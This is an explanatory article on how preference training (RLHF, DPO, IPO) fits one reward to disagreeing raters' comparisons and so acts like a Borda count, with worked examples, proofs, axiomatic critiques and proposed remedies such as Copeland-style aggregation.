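# How Preference Training Aggregates Disagreement: Borda Count, Distortion and Proposed Remedies

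## How does preference training turn many people's comparisons into one score?

Preference training is a stage in building a chatbot in which developers adjust a language model using judgments about which of two responses is better. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. Developers rely on comparisons because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write down what makes an answer good. But the people making these comparisons disagree with each other, and the standard methods fit one score to all of their choices.

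Google (2026) still lists human preference data among the material used to train Gemini after pretraining. In the field more broadly, other models now supply some of the judgments. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the open model OLMo 3 learned partly from 125,000 pairs of responses from a larger and a smaller model, with the larger model's response treated as preferred, and partly from pairs judged by GPT-4.1. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that human preference data remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

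### One comparison, from rater to score

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 response pairs. One prompt in the dataset is "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One response goes through a numbered list of factors in 356 words, while the other is 53 words long and begins by saying that it depends on personal preference. In voting terms, the two responses are the alternatives, or candidates. If a rater prefers the short one, the training record contains the prompt, the short response marked as preferred and the long one marked as rejected. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* specifies the same format for customers' data. The format has no field for who the rater was or how strongly they felt.

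Developers pool thousands of such records. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how this was done for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of four responses gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. To save money, the researchers had only one contractor label most comparisons, so the pool held judgments from many people but rarely two people's judgments of the same pair.

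Next the developer fits a reward model, a function r that gives every response a number. The Bradley–Terry model links those numbers to choices:

P(x beats y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The logistic function σ turns a difference in score into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only differences matter, so adding ten points to every response changes nothing. Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which is the same as minimising the negative log-likelihood:

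L(r) = − Σ log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The loss is a sum over every comparison in the pool. A comparison adds little to it if the preferred response already scores much higher than the other, and a lot if it scores lower.

Suppose 100 raters compare the two necklace answers and 60 choose the short one. Let d be the short answer's score minus the other answer's score. The loss is −60 log σ(d) − 40 log σ(−d), which is lowest when σ(d) = 0.6, or d ≈ 0.405. So for a single pair, the fitted scores reproduce the win rate, which is the share of comparisons, pooled over all users, that the first alternative wins against the second.

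The formula uses the same r for every rater. Treating it as a statistical model means assuming that all 100 people share the same scores and that each had a 40% chance of choosing the lower-scoring answer. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call a person with these scores a "mythical" user. The formula can be fitted to the comparisons even if nobody resembles this user.

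### From score to behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the fitted reward to train a policy, which is the model regarded as a set of probabilities over possible responses to a prompt. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it without human ratings, and an algorithm (PPO, in the case of InstructGPT) changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so the reward model's scores replaced the contractors' judgments on text that none of them had seen.

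The reference policy is the model before preference training, normally produced by supervised fine-tuning. In the standard procedure, it generates the responses that raters compare. Developers also keep a frozen copy and measure how far the trained policy has moved from it.

That distance carries a price, the KL penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for it: the reward model is accurate only on text like the text behind its training data, and a policy free to chase reward can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The objective is to maximise

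average reward under π − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the trained policy and π_ref the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the responses the trained policy produces, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. The best policy under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(x) · exp(r(x) / λ). Suppose the reference policy gives only the long and short necklace answers, with equal probability. With λ = 1, the short answer's reward lead of 0.405 yields a 60–40 mix. With λ = 0.1, the odds become about 58 to 1 and the short answer appears 98% of the time, so a modest majority among raters becomes nearly uniform behaviour. For this reason, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that policy training can magnify small errors in the reward.

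Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula for the best policy round, so that it expresses the reward through the policy: r(x) = λ log(π(x) / π_ref(x)) plus a constant. The constant is the same for every response to a prompt and cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Putting this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

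− Σ log σ(λ log[π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)] − λ log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

DPO trains the policy directly and pushes hardest on pairs that the policy has in the wrong order. Its loss is still Bradley–Terry, so it inherits the assumption of one shared score. In the idealised setting of Gölz and colleagues, DPO arrives at the same policy as RLHF, but real runs can differ. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that DPO enforces the KL limit only at the optimum, not during training, which makes DPO more prone to overfitting.

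Here β always means choice sharpness, or how reliably a person's answers follow their own utilities, and λ always means the strength of the KL penalty. A person's utility u(x) is a number from 0 to 1 for how good alternative x is for them, and they pick x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). For a utility gap of 0.2, that probability is 73% at β = 5 and 98% at β = 20. Gölz and colleagues also use β for choice sharpness, but Rafailov and colleagues write β for λ, and Halpern and colleagues write β for 1/λ and η for choice sharpness. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports the reciprocal of the coefficient in OpenAI's DPO service as its β, so larger values mean stronger pressure from the preference data. Depending on the paper, a large β can therefore mean reliable raters, a strong KL penalty or a weak KL penalty.

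### Two ways to get a 60–40 split

Raters sometimes split 60–40 because the question has a right answer and they judge it unreliably, and sometimes because two groups want different things and each reports its preference accurately.

Raters' scores can be unreliable. Ghafouri and colleagues searched the PRISM dataset for near-identical exchanges that the same rater had scored more than once. In 20% of those pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One rater gave the same stock reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which is hard to reconcile with a stable preference.

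There is also good evidence for settled disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of MultiPref pairs and in 24% of pairs in a second dataset, HelpSteer2. They read samples by hand and concluded that factors such as length, complexity or a vague prompt influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. For example, some people preferred a 356-word answer about necklaces and others a 53-word one. The researchers inferred these reasons themselves and did not ask the same raters to judge the same pairs again, so some of the disagreements may still come from careless answers. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, one rater may also take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, in which case both are consistent but are answering different questions.

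Agreement rates do little to show whether raters disagree because they make mistakes or because they prefer different things. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, raters agreed with each other 72% of the time, and taking the most common label from three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. These figures roughly fit two explanations. Each person might independently pick the truly better summary 83% of the time, or nobody might err and, on each pair, 83% of people might prefer one summary and 17% the other. In either case, two people would agree 72% of the time, and a majority of three would agree with a further person 78% of the time. Researchers on the same project agreed in about 95% of cases after discussing the comparisons, against 65% to 80% otherwise. This result is more informative because discussion can correct mistakes,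 though it can also produce conformity.

Pooled data with one unsigned answer per person can't distinguish a weak preference that everyone shares from strong preferences that conflict. For example, suppose two populations of 100 people both have β = 10. In the lukewarm population, everyone finds the short necklace answer better by 0.04, so each person picks it with probability σ(0.4), about 60%. In the divided population, 60 people find the short answer better by a full point, 40 find the long one better by a full point, and almost nobody picks the answer they find worse. If each person makes one comparison, both pools should show about 60 to 40. The loss depends only on those counts, so apart from sampling error, the fitted lead is 0.405 for both populations and the trained policies are the same. Asking everyone twice would separate the two populations, since lukewarm people would repeat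 their own answer only 52% of the time and divided people almost always would.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. This includes both the rater's identity and momentary lapses, which enter the pooled win rate through the same average. The paper's example is a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and prefer responses that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Outvoting the minority would have been right if their votes had been mistakes, but they came from the students who needed the information.

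### The vocabulary of voting

Add a third alternative to the necklace example, a reply that first asks who the gift is for, and suppose the pooled comparisons give these invented win rates:

| Alternative | Against short | Against long | Against question | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | – | 60% | 55% | 57.5% |
| Long answer | 40% | – | 70% | 55% |
| Question first | 45% | 30% | – | 37.5% |

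An alternative's Borda score is its average win rate against the opponents it meets, and the Borda winner is the alternative with the highest score. The comparison distribution μ supplies the alternatives that raters see, so it determines which opponents an alternative meets and how often. In the table, every opponent counts equally. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* gives the older version for ranked ballots, in which a voter's favourite of m candidates gets m − 1 points, the next gets m − 2, and so on down to zero.

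A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote. The short answer is a Condorcet winner because it wins its head-to-head votes with 60% and 55%. Some electorates have no Condorcet winner, because a majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A.

Average utility is the mean of all users' utilities for an alternative. For a policy that mixes alternatives, it weights each one by how often the policy produces it. Training never measures average utility, and win rates are a poor guide to it. Both populations vote 60–40, but the short answer's lead in average utility is 0.04 in the lukewarm population and 0.2 in the divided one.

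One score per response cannot reproduce the table. If short beats long 60% of the time and long beats the question 70% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that short beats the question 78% of the time, but the figure in the pool is 55%. Minimising the loss therefore means compromising among conflicting choices. A procedure that turns many people's conflicting choices into one ranking is a voting rule, even if nobody chose it as one. An and Du (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that this is true even when designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences, and that they most often end up with Borda's rule.

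## Why does fitting one reward to everyone's comparisons act like a Borda count?

Borda scores enter through the condition that must hold where the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest, although the loss itself doesn't contain them. To see the effect before the proof, suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A over B over C, and the other 40% rank them B over C over A. Everyone always answers according to their ranking, and each pair comes up equally often.

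A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, which makes A the Condorcet winner. B beats C every time. The Borda scores are 0.6 for A, (0.4 + 1) / 2 = 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C. If C's reward is set to 0, the fitted rewards are about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. The reward model therefore ranks B first and predicts that 42% of raters prefer A to B, when 60% do.

### The proof

For a single pair x and y, let p be the observed rate at which x beats y, and let d be x's reward minus y's. The loss on this pair is −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d), and its derivative with respect to d is σ(d) − p, the fitted win rate minus the observed one. Raising x's reward therefore lowers the loss on this pair as long as the fitted win rate is below p.

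But x meets many opponents, and the same number r(x) enters every one of those comparisons. If the developer draws both alternatives independently from μ, the pair x and y turns up with a frequency proportional to μ(x)μ(y). At the minimum, the derivatives for all of x's pairs, weighted by these frequencies, must add up to zero. Dividing by μ(x) gives

Σ_y μ(y) σ(r(x) − r(y)) = Σ_y μ(y) p(x, y)

The right-hand side is x's Borda score, and the left-hand side is the same average taken over the model's fitted win rates. The fitted win rates must have the correct average for each alternative, but they can be wrong for every individual pair.

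Define G(t) = Σ_y μ(y) σ(t − r(y)), the average win rate that the fitted model would give to an alternative with reward t. G is the same function for every alternative, and it rises with t because each term does. Since G(r(x)) equals the Borda score of x, the rewards rank the alternatives in the same order as their Borda scores, including ties.

For G to be the same function for every x, the sum must include x as its own opponent, with the tie counted as half a win. Including these ties changes the Borda scores in the example to 0.57, 0.63 and 0.30 but not their order. When μ is uneven, the ties can change the order, and the proof applies to the scores that include them.

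The example shows how the errors cancel:

| Comparison | Observed win rate | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42.4% |
| A over C | 60% | 77.6% |
| B over C | 100% | 82.4% |

The model misses every pair by 17.6 points. It underrates A against B and overrates A against C by the same amount, so A's average is still 60% in both columns. B's average is 70% in both. B always beats C, which implies a large reward gap between B and C, while A beats C only 60% of the time, which implies a small gap between A and C. Fitting both results gives B a higher reward than A, even though A wins when the two are compared directly. Policy training then enlarges B's lead of 0.31. If the reference policy gives all three responses equal probability and λ = 0.1, the trained policy produces B about 95% of the time.

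### Who showed what

Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014), in *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data*, studied when different ranking procedures recover an optimal order from noisy comparisons. They found that a version of the Borda count and a maximum-likelihood Bradley–Terry fit both do so under a "low-noise" condition that is weaker than the Bradley–Terry model. They called the second result more surprising because the fit succeeds even on data that violate its assumptions.

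Siththaranjan and colleagues extended the connection to hidden context in their Theorem 3.1, which proves that the fitted reward ranks responses in the same order as Borda count when pairs are drawn uniformly. Their proof uses only the pooled win rates, so it covers both real disagreement and careless answers. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved the stronger result that each response's average observed win rate equals the average predicted by the fitted reward. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, allowed opponents to be drawn from any single distribution, not just the uniform one.

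The equivalence also holds when everyone agrees, but then it is harmless. If all raters have the same utilities u and choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, setting r = βu reproduces every win rate exactly, and the Borda order is the true order. When raters differ, this exact match can fail even if each person follows the formula. Suppose half the raters score x, y and z at 4, 2 and 0, and the other half are indifferent. The pool then prefers x to y 69% of the time, and y to z equally often. A single Bradley–Terry model with those two win rates would predict 83% for x over z, but the pool prefers x to z only 74% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that, in general, a mixture of Bradley–Terry models need not be a Bradley–Terry model.

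### The loss chooses Borda, though the data allow other rules

A scoring rule awards points for each place in a voter's ranking. Plurality gives one point for first place and nothing for the rest, while Borda's points fall in equal steps from first place to last. In an appendix, Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda is the only scoring rule, up to rescaling, that can be computed from pooled win rates. Their argument uses an example with two voters. If one ranks b over a over c and the other ranks c over a over b, every head-to-head contest is tied. The same is true if they rank a over b over c and c over b over a. But b gets a first-place vote only in the first case and a only in the second, so plurality scores can't be computed from the pooled win rates.

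Copeland's rule counts how many opponents an alternative beats by majority vote instead of scoring places, so the pooled win rates are enough to compute it. In the example, it would pick A, which beats both opponents. A developer could therefore get a different winner from the same comparisons by changing the aggregation rule.

Because of this equivalence, fitting one reward also has Borda's known weaknesses. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters may gain by misreporting. In the example, A's supporters could claim to prefer C whenever they compare B with C. If just over a third of them did so, B's Borda score would fall below A's 0.6 and A would receive the highest reward, even though nobody had lied about A.

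### What the proof assumes

The derivation uses true population win rates, but a dataset provides only estimates of them, so two alternatives with close Borda scores can swap places by chance. The risk is greatest for rare responses, because two that each make up 1% of draws are compared with each other in only 2 of every 10,000 comparisons. Real datasets are even sparser, so a working reward model has to generalise from similar prompts and responses. Gölz and colleagues set this problem aside and analyse one prompt at a time, as the other proofs in effect do.

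A best fit must also exist. If every rater ranked A over B over C without error, widening the gaps between rewards would always lower the loss, so no finite rewards would be best. Gölz and colleagues note that a finite fit exists if every alternative wins at least one comparison against every other. The example doesn't meet this condition, because C never beats B, but it still has a finite fit. C sometimes beats A and A sometimes beats B, so continuing to lower C's reward would eventually raise the loss. To guarantee a finite fit in all cases, Siththaranjan and colleagues and Procaccia and colleagues add a penalty on squared rewards. An alternative's observed average then equals its fitted average plus a multiple of its own reward. That sum rises with the reward, so the rewards still rank alternatives by their observed averages, provided all alternatives appear equally often.

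The second assumption, that the developer draws both alternatives independently from one distribution, gives every alternative the same set of opponents. Without it, each alternative's fitted average still matches its observed average, but the averages are no longer comparable. Suppose raters in the example never see A next to C. B wins 70% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, yet the fit puts A above B by 0.405, because only the comparisons between A and B affect the gap between them. B's easy wins over C only push C further down. A sports league has the same problem when some teams play only weak opponents. Gölz and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the Borda equivalence to such data.

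Ranking several responses at once, as in InstructGPT, does not break this assumption if each response is a separate draw from the same model. Pairing a larger model's response with a smaller model's, as in part of OLMo 3's training data, does break it, because responses typical of the larger model are then mostly compared with responses typical of the smaller one.

The last assumption is the least realistic. The proof adjusts each alternative's reward separately, but a neural network computes all rewards from shared parameters, so changing one usually changes others. As an extreme case, suppose the reward must be a linear function of length, and A, B and C have 300, 200 and 100 words. The best fit adds about 0.58 points per extra 100 words and ranks A first, even though B has the highest Borda score. This restricted fit matches a single total that gives longer responses more weight, rather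 than matching each response's average. A large network is far more flexible, but how closely it follows the Borda order depends on which responses it can tell apart.

Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem by training on synthetic data. Their alternatives were the numbers from 0 to 1, and the hidden context was a fair coin flip. Below 0.8, an alternative's utility was its number a. From 0.8 upwards, it was 2a or zero, depending on the coin. Average utility therefore equals a throughout, but the Borda score drops at the threshold. By the paper's definition, it is 0.89 at a = 0.79 and about 0.46 at a = 0.81, because an alternative just above the threshold loses to everything below it half the time. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda scores and departed from average utility. This is good evidence that the theorem describes actual fitting, though a one-dimensional problem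 provides little evidence about language.

### Why DPO and IPO inherit the result

DPO minimises the same loss, with λ log(π(x) / π_ref(x)) in place of the reward. This substitution assumes nothing about the raters, so the match between DPO and RLHF that Gölz and colleagues describe still holds when raters disagree. Shirali and colleagues derive the Borda order directly from the DPO loss. For DPO, assuming a free reward means assuming that the policy can give any probability to any response.

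The Borda order applies to the ratio π(x) / π_ref(x), the factor by which training has multiplied a response's probability, and not necessarily to the probabilities themselves. If the reference policy produces A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, then training with λ = 1 gives about 83% A, 14% B and 3% C. A remains the most common response, but B's probability has grown by the largest factor, 1.4.

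Identity preference optimisation (IPO) is another method that trains the policy without a reward model, and its link to Borda is more direct. Shirali and colleagues observe that its objective is the Borda score itself. Including the KL penalty, IPO maximises

Σ_x π(x) · Borda(x) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the Borda winner. RLHF and DPO approach the same policy as λ goes to zero, which is why Gölz and colleagues call the three methods equivalent in that limit. With the penalty, they agree on the order but not on the probabilities. IPO multiplies each reference probability by exp(Borda(x) / λ), while RLHF uses exp(r(x) / λ). In the A, B, C example with equal reference probabilities and λ = 0.1, IPO produces B about 65% of the time, against 95% for RLHF. Much of that difference comes from scale, and a smaller λ would bring IPO closer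 to RLHF's result.

### A Borda score is an average percentile

Siththaranjan and colleagues also rewrite the Borda score, so far an average over opponents, as an average over people (Proposition 3.5), which makes it easier to see what happens to strong preferences. For a given person, a response's percentile is the share of alternatives that the person ranks below it, with ties counting half. The response's Borda score is the mean of its percentiles across everyone. The proof only swaps the order of averaging, so that it runs over opponents for each person and then over people.

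In the example, if we leave out each response's tie with itself, A is at the 100th percentile for 60% of raters and at zero for the rest, for an average of 60. B is at the 50th percentile for the first group and the 100th for the second, for an average of 70. B scores higher because nobody ranks it last. The calculation doesn't measure how strongly anyone prefers one response to another.

Average utility is calculated the same way, but with each person's utility for a response in place of its percentile. The difference matters most at the extremes. Suppose one person's utilities across the possible responses follow a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. Improving a response from 0.5 to 0.6 moves it up 34 percentile points. Improving another from 0.7 to 0.8 adds just as much utility but moves it up only 2 points, because few responses lie in between. Percentiles also put everyone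 on the same scale, so someone who finds all the responses nearly equal has as much influence as someone for whom the choice matters a great deal, as long as both answer without error.

Siththaranjan and colleagues see both a drawback and a benefit in this compression. It works against the low-income students in their college-admissions example, but it also limits the influence of a small group with extreme preferences, and they warn that catering to such a group could be dangerous.

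Because people's answers are noisy, win rates partly reflect how strongly people prefer one response to another. A person who barely prefers one response will often pick the other, so their weak preference has less effect on the win rate. With β = 5, a utility gap of 0.01 gives a 51% chance of choosing the preferred response, and a gap of 0.5 gives 92%. Doubling that gap to 1 raises the chance only to 99%, so win rates still underweight the strongest preferences.

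## When does the Borda winner differ from the majority's choice or the best choice on average?

The Borda winner may lose to the Condorcet winner, which is the majority's choice, or have a lower average utility than another alternative.

In the example from the last section, 60% of raters rank A over B over C and 40% rank B over C over A. Borda picks B although A is the Condorcet winner, so it fails by majority rule. Whether it also fails on average utility depends on numbers that the votes don't contain. These two sets of invented utilities both fit the votes:

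| Case | Raters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good compromise | 60% | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| | 40% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| | Average | 0.6 | 0.94 | 0.2 |
| Poor compromise | 60% | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| | 40% | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| | Average | 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

If B is a good compromise, moving from A to B means each member of the majority loses 0.1 points and each member of the minority gains 1 point, so Borda does better than majority rule. If B is a poor compromise, it does little for anyone, and A's average is more than four times B's. As long as nobody answers in error, the votes are the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only these votes must give the same answer in both and will be wrong in at least one.

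### When the fitted order matches average utility

The college-admissions chatbot described by Siththaranjan and colleagues can either mention the Pell Grant or leave it out. Suppose 80% of students come from high-income families and each lose 0.02 units of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% each gain 0.5. Mentioning it raises average utility by 0.084 but wins only 20% of comparisons, so leaving it out is the Borda winner. With two alternatives, the Borda winner is also the majority's choice, so switching to majority rule wouldn't help. At these proportions, leaving the grant out is best on average only if each low-income student gains less than four times what each high-income student loses.

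The fitted order does match the order of average utility when people's utilities vary around the average in the same way for every response. Call a person's utility for a response, minus that response's average utility across people, their deviation. Theorem 3.2 requires the deviations to be independent across responses and to follow the same distribution for every response. (It also excludes some unusual distributions, in which two deviations never differ by only a little.) Suppose response a has a higher average than response b. Because their deviations follow the same distribution, a beats any third response at least as often as b does, and a beats b more than half the time. So a has the higher Borda score.

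This reasonably describes careless raters, provided they are equally careless about every response. It describes real disagreement poorly, because some responses divide people far more than others. In the A, B, C example, the two groups differ by a full point over A and by only 0.1 over B, whether B is a good compromise or a poor one. The condition therefore fails in both cases, but Borda still finds the best alternative in one of them, which is possible because the condition is sufficient but not necessary for the right order.

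The fitted reward can put the wrong response first even when the majority prefers the response that is best on average, unlike in the Pell Grant case. Proposition 3.3 gives an example. On a scale from 0 to 1, response a is worth 1 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest, b is worth 0.3 to 90% and 0.1 to the rest, and c is worth 0.2 to everyone. The averages are 0.6, 0.28 and 0.2, and in every pair the majority prefers the response with the higher average. But b beats c by 90 to 10, while a beats each of the others by only 60 to 40. If each response's comparison with itself counts as a tie, b's Borda score is 0.6 and a's is 0.57, so the fitted reward puts b first. It goes wrong in the same way in the poor-compromise case.

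Theorem 3.4 shows that no other way of processing the comparisons would always order the alternatives correctly by average value. The proof uses two alternatives, a and b, with values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and a is worth 0.5 to everyone. In one population, b is worth 1 to half the people and 0.33 to the other half, for an average of 0.67. In a second population, b is worth 0.67 to half and 0 to the other half, for an average of 0.33. Half of each population prefers a and half prefers b, so even unlimited comparisons would look the same for both. Any deterministic method will therefore get the order wrong in at least one population.

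The theorem does not establish how large the errors are, and the two populations look identical only because everyone in them always picks the response they find better. Noisy answers carry some information about how strongly people prefer a response. If people choose by the logistic formula with β = 10, the votes on A, B and C differ between the two cases. When B is a poor compromise, A's Borda score is 0.68 and B's is 0.54. When B is a good compromise, A scores 0.52 and B scores 0.78, so the Borda winner is correct in both cases. At β = 20, mistakes are rarer and B narrowly wins the poor-compromise case again, by 0.637 to 0.627.

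Asking for ratings instead of comparisons would solve the problem in theory, since Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting a model to people's utilities by least squares recovers average utility. In practice, a rating of 80 would have to mean the same thing from everyone. Random errors would average out over many raters, but someone who only used the ends of the scale would have more influence than someone who stayed near the middle.

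### Judging the fit by axioms

Another approach does without utilities and judges a method by axioms, which are conditions that any reasonable way of combining preferences should meet. Micha (2025), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, argues that maximum-likelihood fitting suits people who share one set of preferences and report it with errors, while axioms are more suitable when people's values differ. In a longer paper with the same title, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) concentrate on two axioms:

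- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone ranks x above y, the method must rank x above y.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the method must return that ranking.

Borda with unrestricted rewards satisfies Pareto optimality. If everyone ranks x above y, then anyone who ranks y above a third response also ranks x above it, so x does at least as well against every opponent. Borda doesn't satisfy majority consistency. In the example, majorities support A over B over C, but the fit returns B over A over C.

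Real reward models can't set each response's reward separately, so Ge and colleagues study rewards that are linear, meaning a weighted sum of the response's features. This is like freezing a language model's internal representation and training only a final linear layer. They also assume that each voter's preferences are linear in the same features. They prove that minimising any loss in a broad convex family, including the Bradley–Terry loss, can then violate both axioms (Theorem 3.1).

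A small version of their construction, with invented numbers and two features, detail and accuracy, shows how this happens. For 60% of raters, a response's value is its detail plus three times its accuracy. The other 40% care only about detail and prefer less of it.

| Response | Detail | Accuracy | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.50 |
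| X | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.32 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

Everyone prefers Z to Y, but Z gets the lower reward. The best-fitting linear reward adds 0.187 points per unit of detail and 0.128 per unit of accuracy. These weights mostly reflect the large, disputed gaps that separate W and X from Y and Z. Y and Z are so similar that reversing them adds almost nothing to the loss. The result also violates majority consistency, because a linear reward could have matched the majority's ranking of W over X over Z over Y. The theorem proves that such reversals can occur, but not that they are common.

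Ge and colleagues show that if the loss counts only the majority's side of each pair, the fit satisfies majority consistency. It can still violate Pareto optimality (PO), as can every linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority and so treats a unanimous vote the same as a 51–49 vote (Theorem 3.7). They propose a rule that satisfies both axioms, called leximax Copeland subject to PO. It fills the ranking from the top, and for each place it picks the response with the most majority wins among those that some linear reward could put there without reversing a unanimous preference. However, the rule requires knowing which response the majority prefers in each pair and whether the vote is unanimous, and developers who collect one label per pair know neither.

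### Does having one rater per pair rescue majority rule?

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that RLHF works well in practice, despite failing such basic tests, because usually only one person labels each pair. Every win rate in the data is then 0 or 1, so a response's Borda score counts its wins, as Copeland's rule does. They prove that if exactly one person labels every pair, the fit satisfies majority consistency and ranks any Condorcet winner first (Theorem 3.3).

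The condition is fairly realistic, because a second label for every comparison would roughly double the cost and InstructGPT's contractors mostly worked alone. But a "majority" in this theorem is one person. Suppose a different, randomly chosen rater labels each of the three pairs in the A, B, C example. A, the population's Condorcet winner, wins both of its comparisons and comes first only 36% of the time, while B does so 40% of the time. In the remaining 24%, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so all three get equal rewards. If one rater ranks all three responses, A comes first 60% of the time, but the ranking reflects only that rater's preferences. The theorem guarantees agreement with the labels in the dataset, which can differ from what most people want.

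Generalisation weakens the condition further. If a reward model treats 1,000 similar prompts alike, one label on each amounts to 1,000 votes on the same question. The win rates then return to about 60–40, and the model again fits the Borda ranking.

Something similar can happen within a single prompt. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) analyse reward models that score responses through a learned representation. Responses that the representation can't distinguish must share a reward, so the fit depends on their average win rates. A richer representation separates them, but it can also expose cycles that no single reward can fit. For example, suppose that x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each two-thirds of the time. Matching each win rate would require a reward gap of log 2, or about 0.69, so the three gaps would add up to 2.08.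 But the gaps around a cycle must sum to zero. In experiments on three preference datasets, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest excess loss at an intermediate level of detail.

Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majority rule "largely incidental" and attribute it to limited budgets. For datasets with several labels per pair, they propose Copeland RLHF, which replaces the votes on each pair with a single majority label before fitting. With unrestricted rewards, this satisfies both axioms. In the example, it would put A first, which raises average utility from 0.14 to 0.6 if B is a poor compromise but lowers it from 0.94 to 0.6 if B is a good one.

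### Enforcing the axioms

Two papers from 2026 study the linear case. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat the voters as principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, that a developer uses to compare responses. Unanimity is more common among a few principles than among thousands of raters, so Pareto optimality matters more in this setting. Without it, a response could get a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less harmful.

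Pareto optimality can still fail when the reward is more flexible, whether it is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a network with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. The counterexample for polynomials grows with the degree, from 8 responses at degree 2 to 112 at degree 10.

A linear fit satisfies Pareto optimality if the comparison data is balanced (Theorem 4). Each comparison can be drawn as an arrow from one response's features to the other's, and the data is balanced if the arrows have equal length and point in every direction equally often. With such data, a voter's contribution to the loss falls whenever the reward's direction turns closer to that voter's own. If the reward reversed a unanimous preference, turning it towards that preference would bring it closer to every voter's direction and lower the loss, so it couldn't have been the best fit.

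Covering all directions evenly isn't enough if the lengths vary. Equalising the lengths is easy, but even coverage may require reweighting the data or collecting more of it. Majority consistency can fail even with perfectly balanced data, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this axiom is desirable here. If 51% of voters want one direction and 49% another, the axiom requires the reward to follow the 51% completely, and to switch completely if two percentage points of voters change sides. They suggest that a direction in between may often be preferable.

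Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, take the developer's data as given. They add a separate correction, or slack, to each response's linear reward and look for the smallest total slack that satisfies the axioms. Where majorities form a cycle, they drop some majority preferences but keep all the unanimous ones. A solution always exists. However, each correction applies only to a particular response in the dataset, so a developer could deploy only the linear part on new responses. Their second version therefore also penalises mistakes in the linear part.

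They tested the linear part on data from the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements meant to help groups find common ground. In each of 500 sampled cases, five people had ranked four statements. The table shows how many preferences each method reversed:

| Preferences reversed | Bradley–Terry | Nasipuri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| Majority but not unanimous | 22.71% | 1.72% |
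| All | 17.51% | 1.39% |

These are large reductions, but the researchers counted reversals on the same pairs they used for fitting. Their method also fits majority preferences directly, while the Bradley–Terry fit depends on the margin of each vote. The reward had 768 features for 2,000 statements, which leaves a lot of room for memorisation. By their Corollary 1, that many features can reproduce any ranking of up to 769 responses unless the features line up in a special way. The results show that a linear reward can agree with far more of the observed majorities than the usual fit does, but they don't show whether it would also do so on new responses.

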